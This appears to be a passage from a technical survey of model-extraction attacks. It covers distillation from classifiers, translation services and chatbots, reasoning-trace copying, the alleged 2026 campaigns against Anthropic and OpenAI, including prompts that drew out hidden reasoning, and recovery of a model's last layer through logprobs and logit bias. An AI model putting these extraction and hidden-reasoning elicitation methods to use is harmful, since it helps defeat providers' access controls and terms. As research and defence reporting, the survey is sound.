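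These findings are compatible with selection by disagreement because the two experiments compared different models. Jindal and colleagues compared copies that were still learning, so a disagreement could mean that the copies had not yet learned some of the victim's behavior. Krishna and colleagues compared fully trained victims. When those disagree, the answer probably depends on chance differences in training, and learning it does little to help a copy answer real questions.

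Two half-trained copies of a sentiment classifier may disagree about the review "The plot is thin, but I was never bored" because they were trained on few mixed reviews, and the victim's output would help them classify others. They may also disagree about "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance", part of a random-word query from Krishna and colleagues' experiments. The victim model in those experiments rated the query 76.5% negative, but another model trained on the same reviews could easily rate it positive.

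The most useful queries are probably those on which the copies disagree but well-trained victims would agree. An attacker can directly measure only the disagreement among the copies. To approximate agreement among victims, the attacker could remove irrelevant texts from the pool, as MeaeQ does, before looking for disagreement, or check a sample of queries with a second company's service for the same task. The lack of such a filter might explain why disagreement helped so little for the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, since many ImageNet photographs fit none of CIFAR-10's ten categories.

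Providers can use the same signal. *DiMEx* (2026) proposes comparing an image classifier's answer with those of smaller models trained on parts of its data and treating low agreement as a sign that the query is artificial.

### One copy of several services

Xu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Student Surpasses Teacher*, combined victims instead of copies. Their attacker has unlabelled text from a specialised field and wants a model for that field. The attacker sends every text to *K* services and trains one copy to minimise the average loss:

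(1/*K*) Σₖ [ −Σⱼ *vₖⱼ*(*x*) · log *cⱼ*(*x*) ],

where *vₖⱼ*(*x*) is the probability that service *k* assigns to category *j*, and *cⱼ*(*x*) is the copy's. This is the same as training on the services' average probabilities. If one service rates a review 90% positive and another 60%, the copy learns to answer 75%. Xu and colleagues tried both versions, listing each service's answer as a separate example and averaging the scores first. As the formula predicts, the results were similar, for instance 91.57% and 91.58% on film reviews. With translations, which have no scores to average, they simply trained on both services' versions of each sentence.

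The attacks targeted sentiment services from Google and IBM and translation services from Google and Microsoft Bing. The sentiment copies started from BERT and the translation copies from mBART, a multilingual pretrained model. Sentiment results are accuracy figures, and German-to-English translation results are BLEU scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

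| Text | Google: service, copy | IBM or Bing: service, copy | Copy of both | Cost of querying both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84.6%, 88.3% | 87.3%, 89.2% | 89.8% | $5 |
| Financial sentences | 68.4%, 83.9% | 58.7%, 85.0% | 89.8% | free |
| Law | 30.4, 32.0 | 34.2, 35.5 | 34.9 | $10,218 |
| Koran | 14.3, 14.6 | 13.2, 13.7 | 15.3 | $1,801 |

Every copy beat the services it learned from, even when it learned from only one, so much of the gain does not depend on combining services. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to domain adaptation, in which the copy specialises in the attacker's field while the service covers many. If a service's mistakes on financial sentences are scattered, a copy trained on thousands of its answers can learn the general pattern without reproducing each mistake.

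Adding a second service raised the copy's score by 4.8 points on financial sentences but by less than a point on film reviews and the Koran. On legal texts, it made the copy worse than one trained on Bing alone, which cost a third as much ($3,396). Google's translations of these texts scored almost four points below Bing's, and training on both made the copy more like the weaker service. An attacker might avoid this by first comparing the services on a few texts with known correct translations.

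To test the effect of the number of victims, Xu and colleagues divided a set of long film reviews into four parts and trained a victim on each. On a different set of reviews, copies of a single victim scored between 86.2% and 87.7%, a copy of two victims scored 88.3%, and a copy of all four scored 89.2%. The copy of all four did slightly better than a copy of one victim trained on the whole set, which scored 88.6%. In translation, combining four victims did not fully make up for training each on only part of the data. Their copy had a BLEU score of 23.0, compared with 23.8 for a copy of a victim trained on all of it.

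These comparisons use the same texts throughout, so a copy of four victims is trained on four times as many answers as a copy of one. They don't show whether an attacker with a fixed budget would gain more from a second victim's answer to an old text or from a first answer to a new one.

Human labels may also be better value for small tasks. Xu and colleagues estimated that labelling the financial sentences by hand would cost $98. A BERT model trained on human labels scored 97.7% on those sentences, eight points more than the copy of both services. They estimated that human translation of the legal texts would cost $1.6 million, so using the services for that task saves the attacker a great deal of money.

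A model copied from several victim models is not built to match any one of them, so it is less useful to a spammer who needs to predict one particular filter.

### Combining speech recognisers and language models

The closest evidence on speech comes from ordinary training rather than an attack. In *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM*, Prakash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) transcribed recordings with three speech recognisers and trained a new recogniser on the result. Where the transcripts differed, their program aligned the transcripts from the two recognisers that seemed most reliable and used the third to settle each difference. If the third agreed with neither, the program kept the words from the first of the two.

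Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. On clearly read audiobooks, the new recogniser's error rate was 3.38%, compared with 3.40% for one trained on human transcripts. On four sets of customer service calls, its error rate was 9.5% to 12.3%, about one percentage point higher than with training on human transcripts.

As with the translation services, combining models did not always beat the best single model. The combined transcripts of the audiobook training data had an error rate of 1.9%, while one of the three recognisers, Nvidia's Parakeet, had a rate of 1.1% on its own. Parakeet had already been trained on those audiobooks.

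Prakash and colleagues then replaced the voting with a language model that received the audio along with the three transcripts. The new recogniser's error rate on calls fell to between 8.0% and 10.9%, slightly lower than with human transcripts. But the language model was trained on 289 hours of similar calls with correct transcripts, which an attacker might not have. Sending the recordings to several paid services would also multiply the cost. At the 2019 Google prices that Krishna and colleagues quote, transcribing the 960 hours of audiobooks would cost roughly $1,400 per service.

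Developers of language models also combine teachers, usually because each is good at something different. According to *Skill Weaving* (2026), FuseLLM was the first to merge the knowledge of language models of different sizes and designs in this way. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) trains a small model using separate teachers for fields such as mathematics and programming, but it relies on the teachers' internal values, which an attacker does not have.

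## Copying models that write text: translation systems and chatbots

A translation system or chatbot writes its answer token by token, and an attacker who wants to copy it must train a model that does the same. Each query provides more training data than a query to a text classifier, because a 30-token answer contains 30 choices to learn from, while a classifier's answer contains only one.

### How a copy learns from whole sentences

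At each position in its answer, the victim assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens it has already written. It picks one token, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation until it picks a marker that ends the text. The attacker trains the copy to predict these choices by minimising

−Σₓ Σₜ log *c*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁),

where *yₜ* is the token that the victim wrote at position *t* in its answer to the query *x*, and *c* is the probability that the copy gives to that token after reading the query and the victim's earlier tokens. This is the cross-entropy from the first section, added up over every token of every answer.

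Suppose the victim translates "The house is small." as "Das Haus ist klein."

| Victim's tokens so far | Victim's next token | Copy's probability for it | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Das | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Das | Haus | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Das Haus | ist | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Das Haus ist | klein | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Das Haus ist klein | . | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The copy gives the whole translation a probability of 25.4%, the product of the five numbers, and the total loss is −ln(0.254) = 1.37. Half of that loss comes from "klein", so training on this sentence mainly raises the probability the copy gives that adjective here.

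One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry up to 15 bits of information, compared with at most two for a hard label chosen from four sentiments. Most tokens carry far less than 15 bits because the tokens before them make them easy to guess, as with the full stop above. Each token is still only a hard label, but if the service also returned its scores, the attacker could train on the victim's probabilities for every possible token, or use the scores to calculate part of the model, as the next section describes.

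During training with this method, the copy always continues from the victim's words, but in use it continues from its own. An early mistake can therefore lead it into sentences unlike any it was trained on, a weakness that copies of classifiers don't share.

### Translation services

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, began by copying translation models they had trained themselves. These victim models translated German talks into English. One was a Transformer, the architecture behind BERT and today's chatbots, and the other was a convolutional network. Some attackers queried the victim with its own training sentences, and others used three times as many sentences from the European Parliament.

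The table gives BLEU scores calculated against human translations. To measure agreement, Wallace and colleagues also computed BLEU between the copy's translations and the victim's.

| Model | Talks | News | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer victim | 34.6 | 19.8 | – |
| Transformer copy, victim's training sentences | 34.4 | 19.9 | 69.7 |
| Transformer copy, parliamentary sentences | 33.9 | 19.3 | 67.7 |
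| Convolutional copy, victim's training sentences | 34.2 | 19.2 | 66.2 |
| Convolutional copy, parliamentary sentences | 33.8 | 18.9 | 63.2 |
| Convolutional victim | 34.3 | 19.2 | – |
| Transformer copy, victim's training sentences | 34.2 | 19.3 | 69.7 |

Even when the attacker used an architecture and a kind of text different from the victim's, the copy lost less than a point on the talks. Two Transformers trained on the same human translations from different random starting points had a similarity score of 62.1, and every copy was more similar than that to its victim. A sentence usually has many good translations, and the copy probably learns from the victim's answers which ones the victim tends to produce.

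A copy trained on the victim's translations also improved faster than the victim had on the original human translations, probably because machine translations are simpler and more regular.

Wallace and colleagues then copied the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each about 4.5 million English sentences from a public collection of news and other text, and trained a large Transformer on the German translations.

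| Service | News: service, copy | Talks: service, copy | Agreement on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32.0, 31.5 | 32.0, 31.1 | 65.6 |
| Bing | 32.9, 32.4 | 32.7, 32.0 | 67.7 |
| Systran | 27.8, 27.6 | 32.0, 31.4 | 69.0 |

The attack mattered more for a language with little public data. Google's Nepali-to-English service scored 22.1, compared with 15.1 for the best public system. A copy trained on Google's translations of about 2.1 million sentences scored 22.0, so an attacker could beat the best public system by about seven points without paying translators.

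Wallace and colleagues estimated that the data needed to copy an English-to-German translation system could cost as little as $10. Xu and colleagues put the list-price cost of sending their legal texts to two services at $10,218, so Wallace and colleagues presumably assumed free access.

The copies also helped find sentences that the real services mistranslated. When the researchers changed "100°F" to "102°F" in a call for help, Google's service gave the temperature as 22°C. In a larger test, they searched for small changes that would turn a word in the copy's translation into its opposite. They succeeded on 77% to 87.5% of sentences, and 12% to 23% of those changes also worked on the real service. Changes found using a model trained on human translations worked on Google only 8.8% of the time, about half as often as changes found using the copy of Google.

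### Style or ability?

Translation is a single task, and an attacker can cover much of it with a few million ordinary sentences, but a chatbot answers questions about almost anything. In 2023, several groups fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and reported results close to ChatGPT's.

Eric Wallace and Dawn Song, who had copied the translation services, helped test these claims. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained copies with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The copies compared much less well with ChatGPT on tests with known correct answers, such as Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. ChatGPT answered 31%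 of these correctly.

| Training data for the copy | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Mixed conversations with ChatGPT | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

Training on mixed conversations made the copies worse at answering factual questions, probably because it taught them to state facts they had never learned. If ChatGPT correctly names an obscure composer whose name was not in LLaMA's training data, training on the answer mainly teaches LLaMA to produce a name with confidence. The copies wrote fluent, confident answers in ChatGPT's style, and the crowd workers often missed the errors.

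Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation improved style and the ability to follow instructions, but did little for factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. Starting from a stronger pretrained model helped more than collecting more answers. In their view, this favors companies with powerful pretrained models over those whose advantage lies only in fine-tuning, which a rival with an equally good pretrained model could imitate cheaply.

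As the last row of the table shows, about 6,000 questions and answers of the right kind closed much of the gap with ChatGPT on this one test. Copying a narrow ability was therefore already practical in 2023, and the disappointing results came from trying to copy all of ChatGPT's abilities at once.

### Reasoning traces as training data

Since late 2024, developers have released models that write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. These reasoning traces may include mistakes, corrections and fresh attempts. A trace gives an attacker far more training tokens than the final answer does, and it shows how the model reached that answer.

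The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated the value of traces in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It used its reasoning model, R1, to produce about 600,000 worked solutions, kept only those that passed checks, and added about 200,000 other examples. It then fine-tuned six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families to imitate this text, using the ordinary token-by-token loss. This was not an attack, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and allowed others to distil it too, but the training would work the same way with stolen traces.

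The table shows average accuracy over repeated attempts at AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from a US mathematics competition for school students.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% |
| Qwen copy, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% |
| Qwen copy, 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Llama copy, 8 billion | 50.4% |
| Qwen copy, 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Qwen copy, 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Llama copy, 70 billion | 70.0% |
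| Qwen, 32 billion, trained by reinforcement learning instead | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o, which writes no long traces | 9.3% |

The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models is the most relevant to extraction. DeepSeek trained one with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens the correct ones. After more than 10,000 steps, it still finished 25 points behind the other model, which had only imitated R1. Discovering a good way to reason was much harder for a model of this size than learning it from examples.

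Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that copying a model might take few examples. They collected 59,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which at the time displayed its reasoning to users. They chose 1,000 of these that were well written, difficult and varied in subject, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

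| Test | Before training | After training on 1,000 traces |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, 500 competition problems | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 49.0% | 59.6% |

Part of the AIME gain came at test time, when the researchers could add the word "Wait" to keep the copy reasoning whenever it was about to stop. Without this, it scored 50.0%. A copy trained on 1,000 random traces from the same collection scored 36.7%, and one trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3%. The test has only 30 problems, so the copy trained on 1,000 carefully selected traces solved four more than the one trained on random traces and one fewer than the one trained on the full collection.

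### What reconciles the findings

Differences in pretraining seem to explain the apparent contradiction between the *s1* result and the 2023 findings. A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics, and Qwen already solved 84% of the MATH500 problems before it saw any trace. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it to work longer and check its steps, which let it use knowledge it already had. The LLaMA models of 2023 had learned much less in pretraining, so they had less knowledge to use.

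The kind of ability also matters, because a method for checking a calculation helps with thousands of problems, while knowing who wrote an opera helps only with questions about that opera. This would explain why the *s1* copy gained 30 points on AIME but only about 11 on GPQA, where many questions require specialised knowledge. It also fits Gudibande and colleagues' success with questions similar to those in the test, since both groups chose their queries for a narrow purpose.

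The experiments do not show how much each of these factors contributes. Neither *DeepSeek-R1* nor *s1* compares copies of the same model trained on the same questions with and without the traces. On present evidence, an attacker with a strong pretrained model can gain much of a victim's skill at mathematics or programming from its reasoning traces. There is much less reason to expect a small set of answers to pass on the victim's knowledge of the world.

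### Imitation with reinforcement learning

Zi Liang and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on token-by-token imitation with LoRD (Locality Reinforced Distillation). They argued that ordinary imitation suits chatbots badly because developers finish training chatbots by reinforcement learning on whole answers. LoRD also lets the copy learn from text it generates itself. This addresses the weakness described earlier, that a copy trained only on the victim's sentences gets no practice continuing its own.

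For each query, the copy writes two answers. LoRD compares how training has changed the copy's probability for each, and prefers the one that has become more likely as the copy learned from the victim. If neither answer is good enough, the victim's answer takes the place of the preferred one. In simplified form, the copy then minimises

log *c*(*y*⁻) − log *c*(*y*⁺) + clip[log *c*(*y*⁻) − log *c*(*yᵥ*)],

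where *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ is the other one and *yᵥ* is the victim's. The first two terms make the preferred answer more likely than the other. The last does the same for the victim's answer, and "clip" limits its size so that no single example dominates.

LoRD produced better copies than ordinary imitation with the same number of queries in experiments that used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the copy and mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo as the victim. The experiments covered tasks such as translation and summarisation, and the victim wrote no long reasoning traces, so the results don't show whether LoRD would improve on the simple method that worked for R1 and *s1*.

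An attacker can also use the victim model more directly in reinforcement learning, by having it write practice tasks or grade the copy's attempts. The copy may then learn solutions that the victim never wrote. Anthropic reports having seen both uses in the campaigns it attributes to Chinese companies.

### The alleged campaigns of 2026

The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo in February 2026 accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its models. OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

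| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Anthropic's stated grounds for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, alternatives to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Programming, tool use, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
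| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies had gone through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' requests. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

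Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. It described the evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic competes with the accused companies, and in the same post it used the campaigns to argue for restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China.

A larger accusation followed in June. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a letter in which Anthropic described what were, by its own count, 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic sent the letter on June 10 to Senators Tim Scott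 and Elizabeth Warren before a hearing on AI. eWeek also reports that Anthropic blamed actors linked to Alibaba's AI lab, Qwen, a description that does not identify who ordered the work.

Accounts in that campaign would have averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. That may be one reason providers look for patterns across many accounts.

In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the broadest accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory on September 8. They stated that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese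 government awareness".

The agencies listed the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had allegedly copied and the skills they had sought, but did not set out the records behind those lists. Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile. The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the three was publicly available. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, after the stated period.

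OpenAI said on September 30 that the operators had manipulated exchanges with its models until reasoning normally hidden from users appeared in readable form. It said they had not broken its encryption or gained access to stored conversations. OpenAI first noticed the activity in early July. On July 24 and 25, it observed 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, and by July 28, when it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

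Sixteen thousand prompts is far fewer than the millions in Anthropic's case, but it is 16 times the number of traces needed for the *s1* copy. OpenAI could not tell whether all the activity was connected. It attributed a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot, without citing technical evidence, and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". It said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability and that it had fixed its own. In November, OpenAI outlined a wider set of countermeasures in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which is covered in the section on defences.

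### Replies and the question of how much it helped

There are few published replies from the accused companies. Alibaba denied Anthropic's accusation on June 25, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date*, a summary of news reports. Moonshot did not answer a request for comment on the White House's accusation before CyberScoop published its article in July.

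*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by September 18, China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai objected that American companies were describing a widely accepted industry technique as theft and a threat to national security.

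Anthropic and the US agencies also call distillation legitimate in itself. They accuse the companies of disguising their identities and breaking the providers' terms of use. The Fudan commentary's point about the technique therefore doesn't address the accusation, but it matters for any law that would have to distinguish forbidden distillation from ordinary distillation.

It is harder to tell how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a copy has learned. In the experiments above, a thousand well-chosen traces raised a model's scores dramatically, while ChatGPT's answers to a broad mixture of questions lowered them. But the three agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of these companies' development. Piyush Sharma, head of the security company Tuskira, reasoned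 similarly about Alibaba in CyberScoop's article, saying that with so many interactions "the goal was clearly replication".

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, conceded in spring 2026 that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any particular company. The agencies' advisory added names and dates, but it did not compare a Chinese model trained on answers from American models with one trained without them, a comparison that only the companies could easily make.

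### The response in Washington

In a memorandum on April 23, 2026, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. It promised to share information with AI companies and to explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

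Congress had already begun work on House bill 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would give the government 180 days to identify who had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts, and would create a public list of attackers. Officials would then decide whether to place them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations it names. The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to block their property in the United States.

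Such a law would fill a gap, since existing export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026). It would also create work for American companies. Industry groups worry about the burden on cloud providers, and firms that have built products on openly released Chinese models might end up with a sanctioned supplier.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on April 22 (bill tracker The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In May, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill had still not become law in mid-November, when Hansen urged the federal government to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). The full House appears not to have voted on it by then.

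Lawmakers from both parties have also proposed narrower measures. One bill, announced in *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, would let AI companies share more information about attacks. Uncertainty about antitrust law has limited such exchanges between competitors. A second bill, introduced in October, would have NIST, the US standards agency, develop guidance on countering distillation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

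## Recovering a language model's parameters from its output scores

An attacker who imitates a chatbot gets a different network that gives similar answers. If the service also returns scores, the attacker can calculate some of the chatbot's own parameters, much as an attacker could for the small spam filter in the first section. For large language models, the known methods recover only the last layer.

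A language model computes its scores in two stages. Most of the network turns the text so far into a hidden vector *g* of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. The last layer then multiplies this vector by a matrix *W*, which has one row of *h* numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a list of logits, one per token:

*z* = *W* · *g*.

The vocabulary is much larger than the width *h*. LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. All the lists of logits a model can produce lie in a space of at most *h* dimensions, so a LLaMA model's list of 32,000 logits contains at most 8,192 independent numbers.

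### A toy model with five tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of 2. For three prompts, its hidden vectors are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table.

| Token | Row of *W* (secret) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| bird | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
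| fish | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| horse | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

In every row, the third logit is twice the first minus the second. The attacker can work out the multipliers 2 and −1 from "cat" and "dog" alone, and using them gives the correct third logit in the other three rows. Further prompts would only add columns that are combinations of the first two. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here it is 2, the model's width.

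On a real model, the attacker sends more and more prompts until the rank stops growing. Rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact combination of the others, so the attacker estimates the rank with singular value decomposition. This method splits the table into independent patterns and gives each a strength, called its singular value. The *h* real patterns are strong and those caused by rounding are weak, so the attacker finds the width by sorting the values from largest to smallest and counting those before the sudden drop.

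Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models. The width they recovered was exact for Pythia-6.9B and two LLaMA models, and one too low for GPT-2 XL and Pythia-1.4B. For GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, they found 757. The model uses the other 11 dimensions, but too weakly for them to show up at its normal precision.

### How much of the matrix can be recovered

The first two columns of logits also give the attacker a version of *W*. In the toy model, the rows of this version are (1, 3) for "cat", (2, 1) for "dog", (3, 4) for "bird", (0, 5) for "fish" and (1, −2) for "horse". It is the true *W* multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix *G*, whose columns are the hidden vectors for the first two prompts.

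The attacker cannot remove *G*, because a model with the recovered matrix and the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) would produce exactly the same logits. In general,

*W* · *g* = (*W* · *G*) · (*G*⁻¹ · *g*),

so a change to the matrix can always be cancelled by the opposite change to the hidden vectors. Some relationships survive. The row for "bird" is the sum of those for "cat" and "dog" in both versions. Angles and lengths do not survive, and the rows for "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular only in the true matrix. For a model with a width of 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, *W* contains about 410 million numbers and *G* about 17 million.

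An attacker can narrow this down further because nearly all current models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. The scaled vectors lie on a sphere, which *W* stretches into an ellipsoid. Khilar explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) that fitting this ellipsoid leaves only a rotation (or reflection) unknown. More queries can't reveal the rotation, because rotating the hidden vectors and applying the opposite rotation to *W* leaves every logit unchanged.

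Fitting the ellipsoid is impractical for large models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did it for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. They estimated that, at OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, one of the company's smallest models, and $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, and they roughly extrapolated that it would reach thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. They suggest using the ellipsoid as a signature, because the model's owner can easily check whether a full set of scores lies on it, while an outsider would struggle to forge scores that do.

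The layers below are even harder to recover. The attacker obtains the hidden vectors that a nonlinear layer outputs, but many different layers can produce the same vectors. In Khilar's toy network, the inputs to that layer varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in the layer's first matrix could change without affecting any output.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all of a model's logits. In early 2024, OpenAI's interface returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to stop the model from using a certain word.

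Together, these two features revealed every logit. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five next to the token that would normally come first. If *yᵢ* is the log-probability of a lifted token and *yᵣ* that of the usual favourite, then

*zᵢ* − *zᵣ* = *yᵢ* − *yᵣ* − *B*.

Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 10 and a second token has a logit of 2. Adding a bias of 10 raises the second token's logit to 12. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the service returns log-probabilities of −2.13 for the first token and −0.13 for the second. The second log-probability minus the first is 2, and subtracting the bias gives −8, the difference between the original logits. The attacker repeats this with four new tokens at a time. Slightly more than *h* tokens are enough to find only the width.

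With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

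OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the matrix only for ada and babbage. After they corrected for the unknown *G*, the typical error per entry was at most 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights.

The width hints at a model's total size, which companies often keep secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no other immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer. A competitor can't run a chatbot with that layer alone, and would get a far more useful product by training a model to imitate the original.

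### Detecting silent updates

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and looked for uses that would benefit customers. They call the space of a model's possible outputs its "image", which is specific to one version of the model. A single output from a small Pythia model fitted the image of the version that produced it, but not the images of the versions saved just before and after it in training.

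A customer who has recorded a model's image can therefore check whether the provider has since changed the model:

| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update |
| Different logits, same image | A new hidden prompt, or training that left the last layer alone |
| Image changed by a low-rank amount | LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small correction to the weights |
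| Different image | Full fine-tuning |

The LoRA row is a proposal, as the paper gives no efficient way to perform that test. The same comparison could expose a company that violates an open model's licence by selling access to it, even if the company adds a hidden prompt. But the company could escape detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the width of a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from nearly 6,000 outputs. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, suggesting a width in that range. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would raise the estimate. Models of that width usually have about 7 billion parameters, though a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could have many more. Neither the width nor the parameter count has been publicly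 confirmed.

Once an attacker knows the image, about 4,096 logits would determine all 100,000, just as two logits determined the other three in the toy model. Each further output would then take about 800 queries to collect instead of 20,000, which would help someone who wants full scores to train an imitation. The scores also carry information about the prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the scores determine the final hidden vector up to a linear transformation, and uses this to reconstruct hidden prompts.

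### What providers changed and what remains exposed

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a bias still influenced which tokens the model wrote but no longer changed the log-probabilities. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, the change happened around March 4, 2024.

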